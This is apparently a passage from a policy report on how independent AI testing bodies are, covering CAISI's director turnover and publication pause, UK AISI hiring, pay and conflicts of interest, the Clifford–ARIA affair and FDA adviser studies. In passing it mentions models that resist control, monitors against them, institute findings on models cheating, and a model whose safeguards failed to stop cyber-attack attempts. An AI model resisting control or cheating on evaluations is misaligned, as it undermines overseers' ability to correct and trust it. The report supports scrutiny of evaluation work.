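The two fields differ even more in who controls the evidence. A climate scientist who joins the IPCC can examine temperature records and rerun published analyses without a company's permission, but a new member of the AI panel needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. New members will therefore add less to the AI panel than to the IPCC, unless they have recently worked at a developer, evaluation organisation or government institute with access to such models.

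The AI panel can bring in such people before 2029, because its founding resolution lets it form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It could use current evaluators for a single brief, much as the Safety Report changes its writers. They would need to declare their interests too, because an adviser who drafts a crucial paragraph can influence the report more than a member who approves it. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is for a meeting of governments in May 2027, ten months after the first. On the IPCC's timetable, the authors would still be working on early drafts.

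## The US testing centre and its loss of directors

Staff at the US testing centre test models before companies release them, which the UN panel cannot do. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But the government they work for has caused them more trouble than the companies whose models they test. The centre has had three names since 2023, lost two directors between April and July 2026, and still had no permanent head in early November.

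### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in early 2024. Under Kelly, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

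Kelly later joined Anthropic as its head of "beneficial deployments". Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, suggests that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials may have soured its relations with the Trump administration. A cooling-off period is meant for moves like Kelly's, from negotiating access to a company's models to working for that company. Nobody has shown that she was lenient with Anthropic, and OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement. But a cooling-off period could deter candidates for director, because a new president often replaces the director, who would then have to wait a year or two before working in the field again.

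The staff were also at risk. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, according to Lawfare. Probation typically lasts a year, and Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff had not finished theirs. Probationary staff are legally easy to dismiss, but they are also the newest, and in this field they may well have the most current knowledge.

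The institute survived, but in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

CAISI kept much of its expertise through a change of president, a change of name and the loss of its first director. It continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, and that many people considered its technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

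### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

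The department said it had decided to move in a different direction, and it praised Fall's scientific leadership. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of Burns's appointment. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. These accounts may all be true, since officials who distrusted the company would have been especially annoyed to learn of the appointment late.

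Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, had already accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. Anyone who accepted that charge would see a former Anthropic researcher leading CAISI as part of the strategy. In July, when Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI, discussed discouraging the use of Chinese models, Sacks also asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

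A better argument against Burns, whatever one thought of Anthropic, was his conflict of interest. CAISI would have to evaluate Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials that spring, under a director who had come straight from Anthropic. Burns could have recused himself from decisions about his two former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but until May they were the only companies with which the centre had announced testing agreements, so he would have had little work left.

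In Burns's favour, he knew first-hand how such models are built and tested, which is what the centre most needs to know. He had reportedly given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. That would have ended his direct financial stake in the company, but not his friendships there or any outlook he shared with former colleagues. The EU's scientific panel would have accepted him if he had declared his former job, and the UN's panel accepts people who still work for AI companies. Christiano, who had left OpenAI years before he joined the government, could have supervised the work on Anthropic.

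On balance, Burns's background was a reason to limit his role in Anthropic's case for a year or two, and perhaps to offer him a senior technical post instead of the directorship, but it did not make him unfit to work at the centre. The government could have settled this with a written rule before he accepted. A two-year bar on leading the centre after working for a developer, for example, would have excluded Burns but not Christiano. Other researchers at frontier companies will have noticed that Burns apparently gave up his shares and then lost the job within days.

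### The dispute over Biden's advisers

Suspicion of Anthropic's influence in Washington also drew on an older argument about experts in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

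The objection is about who funded the research centre. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

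Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but in his case the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

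Cruz's concern is generally reasonable, because somebody on leave from a think tank may expect to return and will not want to upset its main donor. But the evidence about Buchanan is weak. Anthropic was a new company when he joined the White House, and many people with no connection to it wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Transformer, which is sympathetic to CAISI, also gets most of its funding from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. This is a reason for caution about its praise for the centre's staff, though its financial figures can be checked against other reports.

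### Fall's three months

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit technology research organisation. He did not come from OpenAI or Anthropic. In May he announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements.

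The centre did not become influential under Fall, a director without close industry ties. In June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Fall's office seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders, and the evaluations had little effect on it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon wanted to raise concerns about the safety of Anthropic's technology, it went to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

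Fall resigned in July. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Scoop*. When the department praised Fall in April, it called him the "next Director" and did not suggest that the appointment was temporary. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, later wrote a letter that said Fall had resigned but also that the White House had reportedly "ousted" both him and Burns.

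Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director while also running NIST, which he had led for less than three weeks. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. More than three months later, on 8 November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reported that the centre still had none.

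### Money and staff

Estimates of the centre's budget differ mainly in whether they count a federal loan. ABC News gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that the UK institute has almost six times the budget and more than three times as many staff. The two comparisons imply similar UK budgets, roughly $80 million and $90 million.

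Congress has not increased the centre's funding in step with advances in AI models. It provided up to $10 million to set up the institute in 2024 and up to the same amount to expand CAISI in January 2026. Criticism of the funding crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called the centre underfunded, and OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give it more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger centre, but the centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

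Transformer finds signs of the difference in companies' safety documents. Those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. This is only suggestive, because companies choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported others in confidence. After June 2026, it was even harder for outsiders to learn whether it had.

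### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order aims to promote innovation while strengthening the country's cyber defences.

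A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

There is a sensible case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a particular kind of system could help attackers. But many evaluation results don't carry this risk, and other researchers need them to check methods and catch mistakes. CAISI's own staff had learned from other evaluators' transcripts that CAISI was running one coding test under different conditions from theirs.

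Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the pause and the changes of director (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He was especially concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to publish "as appropriate" under Trump's own AI plan.

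Despite the pause, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber attacks. ABC News' statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" therefore goes slightly too far. But the exception was a report on a Chinese competitor, written with a foreign government's institute. If officials allow reports on foreign models and hold back those on American ones, readers will have accurate information about each Chinese model but won't be able to compare it with American ones.

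### Moving closer to the White House

The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

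On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, White House involvement began at about the time of Burns's removal, and the invitation would explain why Budd sent his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross.

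Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither report gives an example of a changed finding. But an informal reporting line makes such changes harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for Congress to request.

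Defenders of the arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The events of June support the official's view, since CAISI had the test results but people elsewhere made the decision. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and, according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its US counterpart.

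However, CAISI's experts could brief the White House every week without reporting to its staff, and NIST could keep control of hiring, testing and publication. Moving three senior people out of such a small centre would leave it with fewer experienced managers, and there is no sign yet that the promised money will follow.

### Two threats to independence

Industry capture and political control can both distort a test result, but they start from different people. A captured director goes easy on a company because of shares, friendships or hopes of a job there. Under political control, a director may want to publish an honest result and be unable to, or may soften it for fear of dismissal. Membership rules that work against one can do nothing about the other:

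| Rule | Effect on industry capture | Effect on political control |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of company shares | Removes a direct financial stake | None |
| Standing aside from a former employer's case | Reduces favouritism towards that company | None |
| Cooling-off period after leaving | Makes a job with the industry less tempting | May make dismissal more frightening |
| Fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect | Could protect a captured director too | Makes it harder to punish unwelcome findings |
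| Appointment that needs a second body's approval | Gives someone else a chance to examine industry ties | Makes it harder to install a loyalist |
| Duty to publish results | Exposes lenient tests | Exposes suppressed tests |

Without the measure in the last row, the public would have little chance of telling whether the membership rules in the other rows work. The cooling-off period is awkward because a director who can return to a good job in industry has less to fear from an angry president but more reason to please the industry.

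Burns had apparently dealt with one source of industry influence by giving up shares, but he had no protection against the White House. Political control can also become a route to industry capture, because a company that cannot influence CAISI's testers may still get its way by persuading the officials above them. Business leaders were among the people the president listened to in June.

Congress has considered giving the centre a firmer legal basis, since no statute sets out its duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June 2026, would write the centre's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre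 license independent auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Most Democrats found the draft's limits on state AI laws too broad, which all but ended its chances in that Congress.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth. A move might ease the conflict between promoting the industry and judging it, but the president also appoints the heads of the Energy, State and Defense departments.

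Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The first claim is weaker than the second. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, yet the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut the agency's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official. To protect CAISI's judgement as well as its existence, a law would need to give the director a fixed term, list the grounds for dismissal and require publication with narrow security exceptions. The US constitution limits how far Congress can shield executive officials from the president, so the duty to publish may be the easiest of the three to secure.

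## The UK AI Security Institute and its use of short careers

UK AISI has had steadier political support than its American counterpart and several times the funding. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, many of them on temporary appointments. They came from a field where employers move faster and pay more than any government. The institute therefore has to learn from people who may soon leave, often for the companies whose models they have been testing.

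### Hiring outside the usual rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, that open competition would not work for AI specialists, who are used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a "class approval" that lets the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of role without asking permission for each one. In return, the institute must test candidates' technical skills, interview them and report whom it hired. The Commission later raised the number allowed.

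Experts hired without open competition can stay for up to two years, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of those at senior pay levels. Its list for mid-2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), includes fifteen people at the institute, all on temporary 24-month appointments, among them the heads of testing and alignment. Across the civil service, about 7 percent of appointments in 2024–25 were made without open competition, according to the Commission's figures.

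If every technical employee had a two-year appointment and nobody stayed on, half the technical staff would leave each year. The real rate is probably much lower, because the institute also fills posts through ordinary competition, and temporary staff can apply for those.

Hiring without competition brings in scarce knowledge quickly, but it also makes it easier for people in a small field to hire their friends. The institute's recruiters look for candidates at conferences and in "the AI safety community", according to the AI Safety Institute's March 2026 job advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. People found that way may already share a view of which risks matter. The Commission monitors how the institute hires, which helps, but it doesn't check whether the staff think alike.

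Nationality is less of a barrier to technical posts at the AI Security Institute than to most government work. According to the institute's *Careers* page, these posts are open to almost all nationalities, with visas available, while non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Security vetting, which is required for classified work but not for every post, is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, so a researcher who arrives from California on a 24-month appointment could finish it before qualifying.

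The institute also takes people on secondment, meaning another employer lends them for a time. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says it has run an Expert Exchange Programme for placements in both directions since 2023. Secondees raise the same worry as the borrowed advisers in the Biden White House because they expect to return to their employers. None of the fifteen people on the Commission's list was a secondee, and the total number of secondees at the institute is not public.

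### Pay

The institute adds a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for specialists in controlling AI agents, gives these bands:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
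| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up nearly half the salary at the top level. The employer contributes 28.97 percent of base pay alone to the pension, or about £21,600 at level 7. A researcher at that level could still earn more than the institute's director, whose post the government advertised in June 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500.

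These are good salaries for public research. In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, advertised a permanent senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, at £96,000 to £115,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) acknowledge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute still pays less than companies do, but they give no figures. Comparing advertised salaries would understate the gap, because frontier companies also pay in shares. A government cannot match those shares, and a conflict-of-interest rule may require a recruit to sell them.

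In exchange, the institute offers early access to models from several companies, whereas a developer's employee would normally see only their own company's. This access appeals to researchers for a few years, but it may matter less once they have children to support and a London mortgage to pay.

### How long people stay

The institute does not appear to publish its staff turnover, the average length of stay or where its leavers go. Its size is also uncertain. The March 2026 advert gave about 250 staff, while the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the June advert for a director, gave about 200. The adverts may have counted different groups, but an outsider cannot rule out that about fifty people had left. DSIT (2026) reports staff numbers every month, but only for the department as a whole.

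Leadership changes are easier to follow. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed five leaders: Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, Chris Summerfield as research director and Ian Hogarth as chair. By the end of November, at least three of the five had left those posts. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) had mentioned joining only a few months before. A year later the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

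Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The government would like the institute's leaders to stay longer. It expects the director to serve at least three years, although according to the job advert this does not bind either side. In the advert, the director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer. The director is responsible for policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer for the science. The institute could therefore still have a leader if one of them left.

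### Geoffrey Irving's two years

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because progress on safety was too slow and too few senior researchers worked close to policy. The move was also a relief, because safety research inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer, and he had been uneasy with the arguments for accepting that trade-off.

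When he started in April 2024, most of the institute's technical work was evaluations. He worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The institute set up a team for them and later split it into several, because different risks called for different work. Staff could try to break the safeguards companies already had against people using models to make biological weapons, but no developer yet had safeguards against a model that resists control, so staff had to simulate some and attack the simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors to guard against such models.

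*Reflections on AISI*, the essay in which Irving announced his departure, makes a good case for short service. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical details right in the safety commitments for the 2024 Seoul summit, which he could do because he already had the knowledge. Other work took longer to grow into. At first he spent about 80 percent of his technical advising on safety cases, and by the end he spent 80 percent of it on broad advice across most of the research teams. A specialist on a one-year placement could have advised on safety cases but could hardly have given the broader advice.

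Irving left for family reasons, to move back to California and start a non-profit that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Much of what he helped build does not depend on him. The separate teams have their own staff, and the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. He will also continue as an adviser, so the institute can still draw on his knowledge. But this creates a potential conflict of interest, because the institute funds alignment research and his non-profit could apply for its grants.

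When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up safety research for policy, because the research he valued seemed to need a developer's models and computing power. In the essay, he now calls this "a bad take". Some work is easier inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the newest model's internals, but people there easily come to see that work as the part that matters. He argues that this, along with shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink", keeps companies' safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

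The essay describes something close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, which its writer thinks affected him. It suggests that recruits from a company bring its blind spots along with its knowledge, and may need time away to notice them. But it is one person's recollection. He founded an independent research group, so he has reason to think well of independent research, and he was also using the essay to recruit his successor.

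### Shares, former employers and later jobs

Civil service rules require staff to declare shares and other business interests that their official position could help them advance. The department can then tell them to sell the shares or hand control of them to someone else. Managers can also move staff to other work. The institute does not appear to have published its own rule for staff who evaluate a former employer, such as a minimum waiting period or a duty to stand aside.

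Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of the institute, which tests OpenAI's models. The institute's description of her post does not mention any limits on her work involving OpenAI. Such limits may well have existed, and there is no sign that any test suffered. But the EU publishes its panel members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see which ties the Commission had to consider.

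Other rules cover the jobs staff take after leaving. For two years, senior officials must ask their department before they accept new work. More junior staff generally have to ask only in certain cases, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer. DSIT publishes its decisions for senior grades and their equivalents. Of the six people on the 2025 list, two went to Anthropic and one went to the AI computing firm Nscale. None of the six had a job title at the institute.

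The conditions in DSIT's list varied considerably. A deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic's policy team in March 2025. The department barred them from engaging with the British government for three months and from lobbying it for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but allowed them to work on the government's own agreement with Anthropic. The head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The department imposed no waiting period or specific ban on lobbying, but forbade any use of privileged information.

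Restrictions on lobbying make sense for a policy official but do little about an evaluator, whose most useful knowledge is how the institute tests models and where the tests are weak. A former evaluator could use that knowledge at a company without contacting the government. The duty of confidentiality covers its use in principle, but a breach would be very hard to detect.

The obvious remedy would be a waiting period before former evaluators can join a developer, but this would be especially hard for the institute to adopt. Someone who serves two years and then has to wait one would lose a year's pay, on top of having earned a lower salary. Yet people on two-year appointments also start thinking about their next employer almost as soon as they arrive. A narrower, less burdensome rule would let former evaluators join a developer immediately but bar them from preparing its models for the institute's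 tests for six months or a year.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Parliament's hardest questions about conflicts of interest in 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who was outside the institute but had built the taskforce that became UK AISI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September, news broke that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to keep the ARIA post. ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

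Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July. The science minister later told MPs that officials assessed the conflict of interest and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. Anthropic said he had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it.

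Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw a clear conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 September, she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two days later, Matt Clifford decided to resign as chair of ARIA, writing that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, then asked whether ministers would publish the assessment and review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

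McDonald replied on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He listed the safeguards without publishing the assessment, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

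Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. But recusal works best when a conflict touches only a few decisions, and Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI. A chair who stood aside from everything that might favour Anthropic would miss a large part of the job. Burns would have had the same difficulty at the US centre. The ban on partnerships also meant that Clifford's second job restricted ARIA as well as him. The department should have asked him in July to choose between the two posts.

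When Clifford became the prime minister's unpaid adviser on AI, the government published his interests and the agreed safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). If it had done the same in August 2026, MPs could have objected before he started at Anthropic.

### Testing by consent

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on agreements with the main developers, under which it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July. Two months later, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. The White House then asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report,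 but a request from a foreign government had been enough to interrupt British testing.

The government defends cooperation on the grounds that it gets results. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in March that the institute had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister confirmed that the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). A legal power could compel a company to supply a model, but it would be less effective at getting the company's engineers to explain how the model works.

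The institute depends on goodwill, which gives it a reason to be gentle with AI companies. Its published work shows little sign of this, and its July findings on cheating included unfavorable results for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot judge what it may have left out of its reports.

Parliament has no easier access. On 27 November, Byrne's committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White replied a week later, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the company could not provide the full version because it was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Narayan (2026) has not committed the government to a power to compel access, telling Byrne only that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions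 under consideration".

The public has no formal part in the institute's work. Its advisory board consists of national security and machine learning experts, and the institute has no equivalent of the EU's advisory forum, where unions or consumer groups might sit. The institute describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments, which implies that the public influences it through ministers and Parliament. That arrangement is reasonable for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and much of that work has to stay secret anyway. The arrangement is less convincing for research on how AI influences people's views, because the people affected may disagree with the experts about what counts as harm.

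Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and to help set requirements for private firms that test AI. Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. This role would give the institute influence that no developer could withdraw. It would also bring the institute closer to writing rules, which would give the testing firms, their clients and the public a stronger claim to be heard.

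## Medicine and environmental advisers in the United States

The AI bodies are too new for anyone to have measured whether members' ties to companies change their conclusions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, has a much longer record. Its outside advisers declare their financial interests and then vote in public, so researchers can compare the interests with the votes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a different comparison, because administrations of both parties have replaced its scientific advisers since 2017 in the name of independence or better science.

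### What fair balance requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs both agencies' committees. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (Kayatta, 2020), a federal appeals court opinion, traces the Act to the disclosure that the White House budget office had built close relations with an advisory council made up entirely of business officials. Consumers, workers and small firms had no seats on the council. The Act therefore requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in light of its work. It also calls for safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the officials who appoint the members.

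Committees must meet in public, let interested people speak or write to them, and keep minutes. Tatel (2020) explains in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* that, under the government's general rules, the official who appoints members can dismiss them at will and decides how long their terms last.

The balance requirement is hard to enforce because Congress did not specify whose points of view count. According to Kayatta, judges can enforce at least its outer limits, for example by rejecting a policy that allows only people paid by regulated businesses to serve. Within those limits, officials have wide discretion. A scientific committee can meet the requirement with a mix of disciplines, even if no member comes from industry.

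### Disclosure and waivers at the FDA

The FDA asks its drug committees whether a medicine works, is safe and should be approved, but it does not have to follow their advice. Members keep their main jobs and serve overlapping terms of up to four years, and the FDA often adds consultants who vote at a single meeting. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for drug companies, which pay for much of the research on new medicines.

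*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes how the FDA handled these ties in the early 2000s. Before each meeting, advisers listed their shares, jobs, patents, research contracts, consulting work and speaking fees on a form. The FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15 percent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. It could grant a waiver for smaller interests. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA applied two tests: whether the interest was too small to affect the adviser's integrity, and whether the need for the adviser outweighed the conflict.

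Until January 2002, the audience typically heard only that an adviser had a waiver. New guidance then required more detail at meetings about a specific product: the kind of tie, its approximate value, and whether it was with the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that advisers soon complied almost completely. However, they named the competitor in only 1 percent of cases, down from 54 percent, because the guidance did not require it. They also stood aside no more often than before, so the guidance hardly changed who voted.

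### How ties affected the votes

Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but members recused themselves in only about 1 percent of cases. To study voting, they chose one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. They excluded unanimous votes and compared how advisers with and without conflicts voted at the same meeting.

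Advisers with a tie to any affected company were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.10, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Those with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.28). Advisers with competitor ties cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 30 in a simulation in which they voted like their colleagues.

Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie to industry may go with a generally favourable attitude towards it, which might explain why an adviser paid by one company would favour a rival's drug. If so, an adviser who gave up the consulting work might still vote the same way. For ties to the sponsor itself, the ratio was 0.74, which would mean fewer favourable votes, but it came from only eleven meetings. The confidence interval, 0.39 to 1.39, is too wide to show whether such ties lower or raise the share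 of favourable votes.

A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Unlike the earlier study, it separated advisers with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors. The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as probabilities, so the last column below converts them to probabilities, assuming for illustration that 60 percent of advisers with no ties vote for the sponsor.

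| Adviser's financial ties | Odds ratio | Would vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

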